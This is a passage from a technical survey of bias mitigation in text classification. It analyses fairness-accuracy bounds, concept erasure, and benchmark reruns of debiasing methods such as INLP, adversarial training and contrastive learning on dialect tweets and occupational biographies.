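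### The limit on the skewed tweets

With the 80/20 skew and "happy" as the positive class, the two dialects have base rates of 80 and 20 per cent. Under demographic parity, the two dialects' error rates must add up to at least 60 percentage points. The dialect groups are the same size, so overall accuracy cannot exceed 70 per cent.

Even a classifier that could identify every tweet's sentiment would have to make these errors to reach perfect demographic parity. If it called half of the tweets in each dialect happy, for example, it would mislabel 30 happy tweets out of every 100 in African American English and 30 sad tweets out of every 100 in Standard American English. It would correctly label all the happy tweets in Standard American English but only 62.5 per cent of those in African American English, a TPR gap of 37.5 points. The gap for sad tweets would be just as large. Perfect demographic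 parity would therefore make this classifier much less fair by the TPR gap, which is the measure that most of the experiments use.

INLP's accuracy of 67 per cent at this skew is just below the 70 per cent limit, which suggests that the limit explains it. The comparison makes sense only if the test tweets had the same skew as the training tweets. The test set was almost certainly skewed, since Ravfogel and colleagues do not describe a separate balanced test set and assume that training and test data come from the same distribution. Their undebiased model also became more accurate as the skew increased, as one would expect if dialect helped to predict sentiment in the test tweets too.

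The limit still does not explain the result, because INLP probably left a large parity gap. Its accuracy of 67 per cent and TPR gap of 15 points are consistent with a model that correctly classifies 70 per cent of the happy tweets and 55 per cent of the sad ones in African American English, with the two rates swapped in Standard American English. Such a model labels 65 per cent of the African American English tweets and 35 per cent of the Standard American English tweets as happy. With this parity gap of 30 points, the limit allows an accuracy of up to 85 per cent.

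### What perfect erasure has to give up

A method that removes every trace of the group from the features also produces demographic parity, since no classifier can then base its predictions on the group. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much other information such a method can keep. Let $X$ be the original features, $A$ the group and $Z$ the erased features. If $Z$ contains no information about $A$, then

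$$I(Z;X)=I(Z;X\mid A)\le H(X\mid A)$$

Here $I(Z;X)$ is the information the erased features keep about the original ones, and $H(X\mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains about the original features once the group is known. The loss is at least the information the original features held about the group. With two groups of equal size, this minimum loss is at most one bit, however many features there are.

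A loss of one bit can matter, because the bound concerns information in general and a task may depend on exactly the part that is lost. On the skewed tweets, no classifier could exceed 70 per cent accuracy after erasure, even if the eraser kept everything else.

The paper also constructs erasers that reach the limit, assuming that the features take finitely many values and that no value occurs in more than one group. *MUtE* (2026) extends the idea to continuous features. Its ideal eraser applies a different reversible transformation to each group so that all groups have the same distribution afterward, so it must infer each example's group from its features. Where the groups overlap, it sometimes applies the wrong transformation, and the analysis shows that these mistakes prevent exact erasure.

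### The same models on two test sets

Both dialects have a base rate of 50 per cent in a balanced test set, so the bound is zero. A model that relies on dialect alone correctly classifies 80 per cent of the skewed tweets but only 50 per cent of the balanced ones.

Less extreme models follow the same pattern. The two common combinations of dialect and sentiment together make up 80 per cent of the skewed set but only half of the balanced one. If a model recognises each combination equally well in both sets, then

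$$\mathrm{accuracy}_{80/20}=\mathrm{accuracy}_{\mathrm{balanced}}+0.3\times\mathrm{average\ TPR\ gap}$$

where a gap is positive if it favours the common combination. Narrowing the average gap by ten points therefore costs three points of accuracy on the skewed set, unless the model also gets better at recognising sentiment.

The table applies this formula to the 2021 experiment by Han and colleagues, who trained classifiers on skewed tweets and tested them on balanced ones. The calculation assumes that all the remaining gaps favour the common combinations.

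| Model | Accuracy, balanced (published) | Average TPR gap | Accuracy, 80/20 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.6 | 40.1 | 83.6 |
| INLP | 68.5 | 32.9 | 78.4 |
| One discriminator | 74.3 | 20.8 | 80.5 |
| Diverse ensemble | 74.5 | 16.6 | 79.5 |

The diverse ensemble is three points more accurate than the standard model on balanced tweets but would be four points less accurate on skewed ones. The standard model's calculated accuracy of 83.6 per cent is close to the 84 per cent that Ravfogel and colleagues report for theirs, which is further evidence that their test set was skewed.

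INLP loses accuracy on both test sets. If the published TPR gaps are averages over both sentiments, the formula can also explain how the 17 points it lost in the original experiment break down. Narrowing the gap from 45 to 15 points accounts for nine of them. INLP would have lost the other eight on a balanced test set too, so they reflect a poorer ability to recognise sentiment. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, this second kind of loss was about three points. No bound makes this loss unavoidable, and a projection that removed less information about sentiment could avoid it.

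### When equal error rates cost accuracy

Unlike demographic parity, equalised odds never rules out a perfect classifier, because such a classifier makes no errors in any group. In the sample used for telling nurses from surgeons, about 90 per cent of the women are nurses, compared with about 13 per cent of the men, so demographic parity would limit accuracy to roughly 70 per cent. On the same task, joint contrastive training reduced GAP to 4.9 with an accuracy of 94.6 per cent.

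*Embracing Contradiction* (2025), a position paper, concludes that requiring equal prediction rates tends to reduce accuracy, whereas matching error rates often reduces it little or not at all. Matching error rates can still reduce accuracy substantially if the available features predict the label less well for one group. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with exam scores. Qualified candidates average 4 in both groups, while unqualified candidates average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the unprivileged group. The standard deviation is 1 in every case, so the exam separates qualified from unqualified candidates less well in the unprivileged group.

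If half of each group is qualified, the most accurate pass mark is halfway between the averages: 2.5 for the unprivileged group and 2 for the privileged one. Equal opportunity requires the exam to fail the same share of qualified candidates in both groups, so the pass marks must be the same. The normal distribution gives these results:

| Pass mark: unprivileged / privileged | Qualified candidates who fail | Error rate, unprivileged | Error rate, privileged |
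|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 / 2 | 6.7% / 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| 2.5 / 2.5 | 6.7% / 6.7% | 6.7% | 3.7% |
| 2 / 2 | 2.3% / 2.3% | 9.1% | 2.3% |

Raising the privileged group's pass mark harms that group and helps nobody in the other. Lowering the unprivileged group's pass mark lets more of its qualified candidates through, but also many more unqualified ones. Equalised odds would reduce accuracy further, because a common pass mark leaves the false positive rates unequal and the best remaining option is to randomise some decisions in the privileged group until its error rate is also 6.7 per cent.

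Using an approximation to the error rates, Dutta and colleagues prove that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable whenever one group's classes are harder to separate. Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, derive an upper limit on any classifier's accuracy for a given departure from equalised odds. This limit also depends on how much the groups differ statistically.

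Better data can reduce the loss of accuracy. Dutta and colleagues give the unprivileged group a second test, on which qualified candidates average 2 and unqualified ones average 1. With both scores, that group's lowest possible error rate falls from 6.7 to 5.7 per cent. They prove that an extra feature helps in this way exactly when it carries information about the label that the existing features do not.

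### Whether the trade-off is real

All these calculations assume that the labels and the test data are correct. Suppose two groups of 100 people each contain 50 qualified people, but a biased assessor records 20 of those in the second group as unqualified. A classifier that identifies everyone's true qualification satisfies demographic parity but is 90 per cent accurate when scored against the records. A classifier that reproduces the records scores 100 per cent, although it is wrong about 20 people. The 10-point difference in measured accuracy is entirely due to the assessor's errors.

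In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) simulated this situation with COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. They treated the recorded outcomes as true, removed cases until both groups had the same base rate, and then corrupted the labels in a way that depended on the group. Classifiers trained for demographic parity could look less accurate than ordinary ones when scored against the corrupted labels, but they were more accurate when scored against the original labels.

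The result depends on the groups having equal true base rates, as Wick and colleagues acknowledge. When they kept the original base rates, enforcing parity reduced accuracy even against the uncorrupted labels when the simulated bias was weak, and improved it only when the bias was strong. They also proposed a training method that enforces parity on unlabelled data, but a referee objected in a published NeurIPS 2019 review that the method assumes this data is fair.

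Dutta and colleagues prove more generally that, for any data in which one group's classes are harder to separate, there are ideal distributions under which the fair classifier is also the most accurate. In the exam example, if unqualified candidates in the unprivileged group would ideally average 0 instead of 1, a pass mark of 2 is best for both groups. But proving that such distributions exist does not provide evidence that the real data are a distorted version of them. Dutta and colleagues also note that the ideal distributions are not unique without further assumptions.

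The kind of bias matters too. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) study what happens when data from a fair world pass through a biased process. If the process drops people from the data instead of changing their labels, enforcing parity can be the wrong correction. Suppose two groups each have 100 people with strong CVs, of whom 90 are qualified, and 100 with weak CVs, of whom 10 are qualified. Accepting everyone with a strong CV satisfies parity. If half of the qualified people in one group are then missing from the data, that group has 55 strong and 95 weak CVs left. The same rule now accepts only 37 per cent of that group, compared with 50 per cent of the other. Closing this gap would move away from the rule that was fair in the full population. In simulations by Wick and colleagues, two ordinary fairness methods overcorrected in this way when the training data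 had a selection bias.

The dialect tweets are a rare case in which the bias is known, because researchers introduced the skew themselves. The balanced test set therefore shows whether a method has undone that skew, but not how accurate the method would be on the tweets people actually send, because researchers also chose the equal proportions.

The labels in the biographies come from how people describe their own work, so few of them are likely to be wrong in the way that a biased assessor's records are. Discrimination may be one reason so few of the surgeons are women, but a classifier cannot correct that by labelling some male surgeons as nurses. A more sensible aim is to correctly identify the same share of male and female surgeons, and better features can bring a classifier closer to that without reducing its accuracy.

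## The same methods rerun under common tuning

Most debiasing methods outperform their baselines in the papers that proposed them. But the researchers tuned their methods and baselines in different ways, and a badly tuned baseline makes any new method look good. A better test is to run every method in the same code, search each one's settings, and pick the final models by a single rule. Shen and colleagues ran such a test in 2022 to demonstrate their fairlib library.

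### The fairlib benchmark

The benchmark covers eight debiasing methods and a plain model on the dialect tweets and the biographies, with five random seeds for every method except INLP. For each method, Shen and colleagues kept the settings and the training epoch with the lowest distance to the optimum (DTO).

One of the eight methods, *balanced resampling*, changes only the training data. In each class, it randomly drops examples from the larger group until both groups are the same size. On the tweets, this leaves 10,000 examples of each combination of dialect and sentiment, or 40,000 of the original 100,000. The full biography collection has 17,236 biographies of female nurses and 1,735 of male nurses, so resampling would discard about nine in ten of the female nurses' biographies.

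| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Fairness | DTO | Biographies: accuracy | Fairness | DTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.3 | 61.2 | 47.7 | 82.3 | 85.1 | 23.2 |
| Balanced resampling | 75.4 | 87.8 | 27.5 | 83.8 | 90.5 | 18.7 |
| One discriminator | 75.6 | 89.3 | 26.6 | 81.7 | 90.7 | 20.5 |
| Diverse ensemble | 75.6 | 90.4 | 26.3 | 81.9 | 90.6 | 20.4 |
| Diverse ensemble with label | 75.0 | 90.9 | 26.6 | 81.9 | 89.0 | 21.2 |
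| Contrastive | 75.7 | 87.8 | 27.2 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 23.9 |
| INLP | 73.3 | 85.6 | 30.3 | 82.3 | 88.6 | 21.0 |

On the tweets, the DTOs of all the debiasing methods except INLP are within 1.3 points of one another. This is partly because the methods still misclassify about a quarter of the tweets, which makes DTO less sensitive to differences in GAP. At an accuracy of about 75.5 and a GAP of about 10, one point of accuracy changes DTO by 0.9, while one point of GAP changes it by only 0.4. The diverse ensemble's GAP is 2.6 points lower than that of contrastive training, but its DTO is only 0.9 lower.

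Making the discriminators diverse also matters less than it did in 2021. In the original experiment, the diverse ensemble's GAP was 3.7 points lower than a single discriminator's. In the rerun, the difference is 1.1 points on the tweets and almost zero on the biographies.

Contrastive training has the worst DTO on the biographies, slightly worse than the plain model's. Its fairness score is 0.8 points lower than the plain model's, or about one standard deviation. The library weights the two contrastive losses separately, so the search could have departed from the original objective's equal weights, but that option evidently did not help. The single discriminator and the diverse ensemble cut GAP from 14.9 to about 9.3 and lost roughly half a point of accuracy.

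Balanced resampling had the best DTO on the biographies and was the only method that raised accuracy there. The gain in accuracy is hard to explain, because resampling discards data and the test set has the same gender skew as the original training set. The gain did not recur in *Balancing the Scales* (2024), where resampling halved GAP but lowered accuracy from 81.0 to 79.2 per cent.

Shen and colleagues ran INLP only once because its results after a given number of rounds depend heavily on the random seed. They could have chosen the best number of rounds for each seed, but considered this unfair to the other methods, whose settings stayed fixed across seeds. The single run may have given unusually good results. *Balancing the Scales* reports an average INLP accuracy of 63.5 per cent (standard deviation 3.6) and an average GAP of 24.1 (standard deviation 5.4) over five seeds on the tweets,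 both about ten points worse than in fairlib.

### How far the scores moved

The next table gives GAP on the tweets in three papers that used the same skewed training data and balanced test data. The first column combines the average gaps Han and colleagues published for the two sentiments, so it slightly understates the average GAP of the individual runs.

| Method | Han and colleagues, 2021 | Shen and colleagues, 2021 | Shen and colleagues, 2022 (fairlib) |
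|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 41.0 | 40.2 | 38.8 |
| INLP | 33.8 | 36.8 | 14.4 |
| One discriminator | 22.2 | – | 10.7 |
| Diverse ensemble | 18.5 | 30.6 | 9.6 |
| Contrastive, joint | – | 13.9 | 12.2 |

Results for the plain model and contrastive training hardly changed between the second and third columns, while GAP fell by 21 points for the diverse ensemble and by 22 for INLP. Joint contrastive training had led the ensemble by almost 17 points but now trailed it by 2.6. The original ranking on this dataset therefore mostly reflected how well each method had been tuned, and contrastive training was the only debiasing method already close to its best.

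Compared with the 2021 experiment, the diverse ensemble gained a point of accuracy while its GAP halved, and INLP gained almost five points while its GAP fell by more than half. Shen and colleagues credit the improvement to a better search over settings and a better way of choosing models. A different preference between accuracy and fairness would not be enough to explain it, because the earlier settings were worse on both measures. Unfamiliarity with the ensemble cannot be the reason either, since its designers, Han, Baldwin and Cohn, also co-wrote the contrastive paper.

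*Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* suggests another cause, fine-tuning BERT. It copies the fairlib scores for INLP and the adversarial ensemble and labels them as results with a fine-tuned BERT, next to lower scores from a frozen encoder. Fine-tuning BERT can't explain the higher scores on the tweets, because the encoder there is DeepMoji and, as the paper notes, the raw text is not available. On the biographies, fairlib's plain model is as accurate as the contrastive paper's plain model with frozen BERT, so there is no sign that fairlib used a stronger encoder.

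In the contrastive paper, the ensemble's GAP had a standard deviation of 2.9 points over ten runs, and its change in the later rerun was seven times as large. A standard deviation over random seeds measures how much results vary by chance once the settings are fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty about whether those settings were good.

### Choosing one model per method

Even with thorough tuning, the ranking of two methods can depend on which model is chosen to represent each. This is the case for INLP and contrastive training on the biographies, where their frontiers cross. Among models with an accuracy of at least 70 per cent, the best fairness score in fairlib is about 95 for INLP and 89 for contrastive training. Among models with a fairness score of at least 96, the best accuracy is about 53 per cent for contrastive training and 49 for INLP.

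The full results in *Fair Enough* show how much the choice of selection rule matters. Han and colleagues used each of seven rules to pick, on the development set, from models already trained with fairlib on the biographies with four groups. The table gives the picked models' DTO on the test set, with the best value for each rule in bold.

| Rule | INLP | One discriminator | Diverse ensemble | One discriminator with label |
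|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest DTO | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |
| Highest accuracy | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest accuracy, fairness at least 5 points above plain | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | **39.5** |
| Highest accuracy, fairness at least 10 points above plain | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | **39.0** |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
| Highest fairness, accuracy at most 5 points below plain | 41.9 | 41.2 | **40.4** | 43.8 |
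| Highest fairness, accuracy at most 10 points below plain | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |

A researcher could thus present any of the four methods as the best by choosing a suitable rule, but some of the rules are poor. Under "highest fairness", INLP's model has a fairness score of 100 and an accuracy of 29.8 per cent, the same accuracy a classifier gets by predicting "professor" for everyone. The label-aware discriminator's model is nearly as extreme, with a fairness score of 99.0 and an accuracy of 37.9 per cent. The diverse ensemble has the best DTO under this rule because its fairest model is less extreme, with a fairness score of 88.6, the lowest of the four.

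Chance also affects which method comes out ahead. Under "highest accuracy", INLP has the worst DTO of the four on the development set and the best on the test set. The leading method differs between the two sets under four of the seven rules. This is not surprising when the data are split among 28 occupations and four groups. Only about 30 per cent of the biographies have both labels, which leaves 221 rappers in the training set, about 1 per cent of them women from less wealthy countries. The test set is less than half as large and probably has one such person or none. If it has one, a single prediction can change that group's true positive rate from 0 to 100 per cent.

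The rules that set limits on accuracy or fairness at least correspond to decisions a user might make. Under these rules, the adversarial methods rank above INLP on this dataset, but no adversarial method consistently ranks above the others.

### The area under the frontier

Han and colleagues propose to avoid selection by scoring a method's whole frontier. For every level of accuracy $a$, let $F(a)$ be the best fairness that the method reaches without falling below that accuracy. The score is the area under this curve,

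$$\mathrm{area}=\int F(a)\,da$$

Equivalently, one can measure the area between the frontier and the ideal point, which is smaller for a better method. The choice of ideal point can change a ranking by DTO but not a ranking by area, because moving the point changes every method's area by the same amount.

Suppose a method produces three models, with accuracy and fairness of (80, 60), (70, 80) and (50, 90), and the calculation starts at an accuracy of 30. The best fairness is 90 for accuracies from 30 to 50, 80 from 50 to 70, and 60 from 70 to 80. With scores written as fractions, the area is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.40.

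On the biographies, again with four groups, the areas in hundredths are 39.8 for INLP, 43.6 for the single discriminator, 44.0 for the label-aware discriminator and 44.5 for the diverse ensemble. Han and colleagues conclude that the diverse ensemble is slightly better overall than the label-aware discriminator, although the label-aware discriminator has the lowest DTO when DTO is also the selection rule. The difference of 0.5 between their areas is small, equal to one point of fairness across 50 points of accuracy, and the paper gives no margin of error for it.

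A more basic weakness of the measure is that almost half of the area in the example comes from accuracies below 50 per cent, where few people would use the classifier. Raising the least accurate model's fairness by eight points would add 0.016 to the area, while the same improvement to the most accurate model would add only 0.008. Han and colleagues therefore also define a *partial area*, which counts only the part of the frontier above a chosen accuracy or fairness, or within a chosen DTO. With an accuracy floor of 70 per cent, only the last term of the example remains. The partial area is more relevant to a user, but it again requires a choice that can affect the ranking.

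Drawing a frontier also takes many models, and a method's frontier can cover more area merely because researchers tried more settings for it. In *You Only Debias Once* (2025), each baseline's frontier on a dataset of online comments required 20 models. The paper's own method needs only one, because the user can adjust the trade-off between accuracy and fairness after training. Anyone deploying an ordinary method still has to choose one of its models.

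Another option is to state how much fairness counts relative to accuracy. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) does this for 16 language models that classify biographies from a prompt, using 29 weights on the demographic parity gap between men and women. At a weight of zero only accuracy counts, and at an infinite weight only the gap does. An explicit weight makes the preference visible, but an extreme weight still selects a useless model. One model that is optimal at some weight has an accuracy of 28.7 per cent, lower than always answering "professor" would achieve.

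### Reruns from 2024 to 2026

Several later papers reran some of the same methods on the biographies. *Balancing the Scales* selected models by DTO, as fairlib did. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, considered only models that kept at least 95 per cent of the plain model's accuracy, and chose the one with the lowest average of GAP and a measure of demographic parity. Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *KINDER*, compared projection methods and chose settings by task performance alone. *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025) also includes INLP and the adversarial ensemble. The table adds the original INLP result and the two earlier comparisons.

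| Source | Plain: accuracy | GAP | INLP: accuracy | GAP | Adversarial ensemble: accuracy | GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravfogel and colleagues | 80.9 | 18.4 | 75.2 | 9.5 | – | – |
| Shen and colleagues, contrastive paper | 82.2 | 16.7 | 79.4 | 15.5 | 79.7 | 16.8 |
| Shen and colleagues, fairlib | 82.3 | 14.9 | 82.3 | 11.4 | 81.9 | 9.4 |
| *Balancing the Scales* | 81.0 | 16.4 | 80.2 | 9.7 | 80.8 | 8.5 |
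| *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* | – | – | 74.3 | 7.9 | 60.2 | 6.1 |
| Shi and colleagues | 79.8 | 15.6 | 71.7 | 9.7 | – | – |
| Mogharabin and colleagues | 80.9 | 16.2 | 80.7 | 14.9 | – | – |

The plain model's accuracy varies by 2.5 points across these papers and its GAP by 3.5. INLP's accuracy varies by more than 10 points and the ensemble's by more than 20, so most of the disagreement comes from how the researchers set up the debiasing. Part of it comes from their selection rules. Mogharabin and colleagues selected for performance, and their INLP model was almost as accurate as the plain one and only slightly fairer.

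The low accuracy in Shi and colleagues' rerun probably has a different cause. They set a floor at 95 per cent of the plain model's accuracy, which would be 75.8 per cent, and INLP reached only 71.7. When no candidate reaches the floor, they select the most accurate one. A few rounds of INLP usually reduce accuracy only slightly, so their search may have included only runs with many rounds.

Their tweet results also vary widely among methods called "adversarial debiasing". An adversary on the predictions left a GAP of 30.4 at an accuracy of 71.0 per cent. Two methods that apply the adversary to the representation and account for the true label had GAPs of 11.9 and 12.8, with accuracies of 75.0 and 73.4 per cent. INLP had a GAP of 15.3, but its accuracy was only 62.4 per cent. In Mogharabin and colleagues' tweet experiment, INLP did not reduce GAP (17.5 before, 17.9 after). Mogharabin and colleagues'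 plain model had an accuracy of 80.1 per cent, far above the usual 72, so their tweet scores are not comparable with the others.

*Balancing the Scales* is the closest to an independent check of fairlib, because a different research group tuned the methods and also selected by DTO. On the tweets, the diverse ensemble again did well, with a GAP of 11.6 at 75.6 per cent accuracy, and resampling had a GAP of 10.4 at 75.4 per cent. *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models* (2024) found a similar order on a reduced version of the biographies. DTO was 5.9 with one discriminator, 6.2 with the diverse ensemble, 6.5 with resampling, 9.1 with INLP and 10.1 without debiasing.

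The main subject of *Balancing the Scales* is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The program chooses an occupation for each biography and receives a positive reward if it is right and a negative one if it is wrong. To counter bias, the size of the reward depends on how rare the person's group $g$ is within the true class $y$:

$$w(y,g)=\frac{1}{2\,P(g\mid y)}$$

Each male nurse is weighted at about 5.5 and each female nurse at 0.55, so the two groups have equal total weight. Using the same weights in an ordinary cross-entropy loss is simpler and gave the lowest GAP on the biographies, 7.1, with an accuracy of 80.1 per cent. The fairest of the three reinforcement learning algorithms had a GAP of 8.5 and an accuracy of 79.2 per cent. That algorithm and one of the others failed to recognise anyone in two very rare occupations. Both genders then have a true positive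 rate of zero, which counts as perfectly fair. If the gaps in those two occupations had been 20 points each, the GAP of 8.5 would have been 10.0.

The weighted loss also shows how much the implementation matters. An earlier version by Han and colleagues, equivalent in theory, had an accuracy of 75.7 per cent and a GAP of 13.9.

None of these later papers reran joint contrastive training, but *Fair Text Classification* retuned several other methods on the biographies with a newer encoder, built on the 7-billion-parameter language model Mistral. Replacing BERT with this encoder raised the plain model's accuracy from 82.3 to 85.5 per cent but its fairness score only from 85.1 to 86.1, so the better encoder removed little of the bias by itself. With the newer encoder, an adversary raised fairness to 90.3 and lowered accuracy to 84.8. Adding resampling brought fairness to 91.4 and accuracy to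 84.3.

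## Whether hiding the group makes predictions fairer

Adversarial debiasing, projection and contrastive training are all based on the idea that the final classifier cannot treat groups differently if the representation contains nothing about a person's group. Whether these methods really hide the group is a separate question from whether hiding it makes error rates more equal.

### A discriminator at the level of guessing

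Elazar and Goldberg examined the first issue on tweets with equal numbers of each combination of dialect and sentiment. They trained an encoder against a discriminator for dialect. After 50 passes through the data, the discriminator was right 49.0 per cent of the time, which is about chance. They then froze the encoder and trained an attacker with the same architecture as the discriminator on the same tweets. The attacker identified the dialect 56.0 per cent of the time, and 59.7 per cent in a test with 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never processed. Without adversarial training the figure was 64.5 per cent, so the training had removed only some of the information. For gender, in a task of predicting whether a tweet mentions another user, adversarial training reduced the attacker's accuracy only from 60.1 to 58.5 per cent.

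One reason is that the discriminator is trained against an encoder that keeps changing, while the attacker is trained on a fixed one. If the encoder and discriminator keep reversing each other's changes, the discriminator is right about half the time on average. But whenever training stops, the features can still separate the dialects, and a new classifier only has to learn which feature values currently go with which dialect.

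Elazar and Goldberg ruled out overfitting as the explanation, because an attacker also did well on tweets from the encoder's own training set. Rare words seem to account for some of the leakage. The tweets that at least nine of ten attackers classified correctly contained rarer words than those on which the attackers were evenly split, and training seldom adjusts how the encoder treats a rare word. Most of the leakage, however, came from the recurrent layer, which processes the words in sequence. Combining the word vectors of a well-guarded encoder with the recurrent layer of a leaky one produced leakage of 67.8 per cent, compared with 59.3 per cent for the opposite combination.

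### What a linear attacker misses

Leakage also depends on the kind of attacker. Suppose a feature is 1 or −1 for women and 2 or −2 for men, with both signs equally common. Both groups average zero, so a logistic regression cannot achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, but an attacker that can square the feature identifies everyone's gender.

INLP removes the directions that linear classifiers use, so testing it with a linear attacker largely repeats its training procedure. When Iskander and colleagues trained attackers on word vectors after INLP, the linear attacker recovered gender 55.0 per cent of the time and the nonlinear one 94.4 per cent.

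A linear edit can even make the group easier to identify. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) covers pretrained models that classify a table row by comparing it with labelled example rows. After preprocessing removed each column's linear correlation with the protected attribute, the model predicted that attribute with 100 per cent accuracy, and its predictions could become less fair. This is probably because the edit leaves a trace. For instance, if a column holds whole numbers and the edit subtracts 0.3 from only one group's values, the decimals reveal the group. Editing only the example rows greatly reduced the problem.

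### Leakage beside fairness

In their 2022 follow-up to the contrastive paper, Shen and colleagues measured leakage with a nonlinear attacker for eight methods. Two methods, FairBatch and EO-GLB, change the training without trying to hide the group. FairBatch adjusts how often it samples each group, and EO-GLB penalises differences between the groups' losses. A third, Gate, gives the classifier the group label as an input and balances the training data so that that label alone does not help predict the class.

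| Method | Tweets: leakage | Fairness | Biographies: leakage | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 87.9 | 61.2 | 98.0 | 85.1 |
| INLP | 86.7 | 85.6 | 97.6 | 88.6 |
| Adversarial ensemble | 78.8 | 90.4 | 88.6 | 90.6 |
| FairBatch | 88.4 | 90.6 | 98.0 | 89.5 |
| EO-GLB | 85.7 | 90.1 | 97.2 | 88.4 |
| Gate | 100.0 | 90.1 | 100.0 | 90.4 |
| Contrastive, joint | 54.2 | 88.1 | 76.3 | 84.3 |
| Contrastive, within each class | 80.1 | 84.1 | 84.9 | 85.2 |

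On the tweets, INLP raised fairness by 24 points but reduced leakage by only one. FairBatch had the highest fairness score and leaked as much as the plain model. Joint contrastive training hid the dialect almost completely, but four methods that leaked far more were fairer. On the biographies, joint contrastive training reduced leakage by 22 points but did not make the classifier fairer.

Gate had the best DTO of the eight on both datasets, at 25.8 on the tweets and 18.9 on the biographies. Dialect information can help a classifier because the same word may express different feelings in the two dialects. On the biographies, much of Gate's success may come from balanced training rather than the group label, since resampling without that label reached a DTO of 18.7 in the fairlib benchmark. Gate also requires each person's group at prediction time, and this information may be unavailable or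 prohibited in a deployed system.

The kind of attacker can change the ranking here too. On the biographies, the adversarial ensemble leaked less than joint contrastive training when tested with the original contrastive paper's linear attacker (71.4 against 75.2), but more with the nonlinear attacker (88.6 against 76.3). However, the researchers had also retuned the models between the two tests.

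### How much the correlation can support

Shen and colleagues also found that the correlation between low leakage and high fairness was 0.07 on the tweets and −0.22 on the biographies. They conclude that there is little or no linear relationship. To calculate the correlations, they fitted a two-dimensional normal distribution to five runs of each method. They then sorted the methods into five groups, such as the two contrastive ones or Gate alone, and drew 20,000 random points from each group so that all groups counted equally.

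The resulting 100,000 points contain no more information than the 40 runs behind them, and runs of the same method differ mostly because of the random seed, so the relevant sample is the eight methods. On the tweets, the correlation between the methods' published averages, with the same weighting, is 0.06, almost the same as the published correlation. It rises to 0.34 without Gate and falls to −0.29 if the plain model is left out instead. Even if the eight methods were a random sample of all debiasing methods, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.7 to 0.7. On the biographies, the correlation between the averages is −0.50, further from zero than the published figure, and the variation between runs looks too small to explain the difference.

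A different selection of methods gives a very different result. Iskander and colleagues compared five versions of the same tweet features, the original and four with the dialect partly erased. The correlation between leakage and GAP across the five versions is 0.99, so the less a version leaked, the fairer its classifier was. The erasure methods can affect fairness only by removing information, whereas FairBatch, EO-GLB and Gate work in other ways.

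Eight methods are too few to establish that leakage and fairness are unrelated, but joint contrastive training on the biographies shows that less leakage does not always mean more fairness.

### Why the error rates can stay unequal

Even perfect hiding would not be enough. Take 100 tweets of each combination of dialect and sentiment, and let the representation consist of one feature, the predicted sentiment:

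| Dialect | Happy tweets predicted happy | Sad tweets predicted happy | All tweets predicted happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 90 | 10 | 100 of 200 |
| African American English | 70 | 30 | 100 of 200 |

The classifier predicts "happy" equally often for both dialects, so no attacker can infer the dialect from the feature, and leakage is 50 per cent. But it classifies 90 per cent of the tweets in one dialect correctly and only 70 per cent in the other, which gives a GAP of 20. Adding a second feature that recorded the dialect but had zero weight in the final classifier would raise leakage to 100 per cent without changing any predictions.

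The example also shows an error in a proof by Elazar and Goldberg, who argue that on balanced data, a representation without group information guarantees equalised odds. Their argument establishes demographic parity but not equalised odds. On balanced data, demographic parity means that the true and false positive rates add up to the same total in both groups. In the table both totals are 100 per cent, but the individual rates differ between the groups.

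If the groups have different base rates, hiding the group perfectly makes equal error rates impossible for any classifier whose predictions are related to the label. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, prove that making the features independent of the group among people with the same label, instead of across the whole dataset, does equalise error rates.

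They tested both kinds of hiding on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. To enlarge the difference in base rates, they removed half of the positive examples from the group that had fewer. For the Dutch census, where the task is to predict whether someone has a high-level occupation, this left base rates of 20 per cent for women and 62 per cent for men. They used AUROC to measure how well an attacker could recover the group. Here, AUROC is the probability that the attacker scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other, and guessing gives 0.5. Hiding gender lowered the attacker's AUROC from 0.77 to 0.52 and the parity gap from 30 points to 1. However, the equalised-odds gap rose from 5 points to 31, and the AUROC for predicting occupation fell from 0.90 to 0.71. Hiding gender only within each label kept the AUROC for occupation at 0.89.

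The equalised-odds gaps for all seven tasks, in percentage points, were:

| Task | Plain | Group hidden | Group hidden within each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 28 | 40 | 8 |
| Dutch census (occupation) | 5 | 31 | 3 |
| Communities (violent crime) | 20 | 28 | 28 |
| Taiwan (credit default) | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| X-rays (fluid in the lungs) | 10 | 5 | 2 |
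| X-rays (enlarged heart) | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Complete hiding widened the gap in four tasks and narrowed it in three. The results also depend on the decision threshold. On Adult, at the usual threshold of 0.5 rather than one chosen on validation data, hiding the group reduced the gap from 39 points to 6, because the model then predicted few high incomes for anyone. The last column may be too favourable. The paper's list of individual runs shows gaps of 41 to 48 points on Adult for hiding within each label, possibly because those runs used a different configuration.

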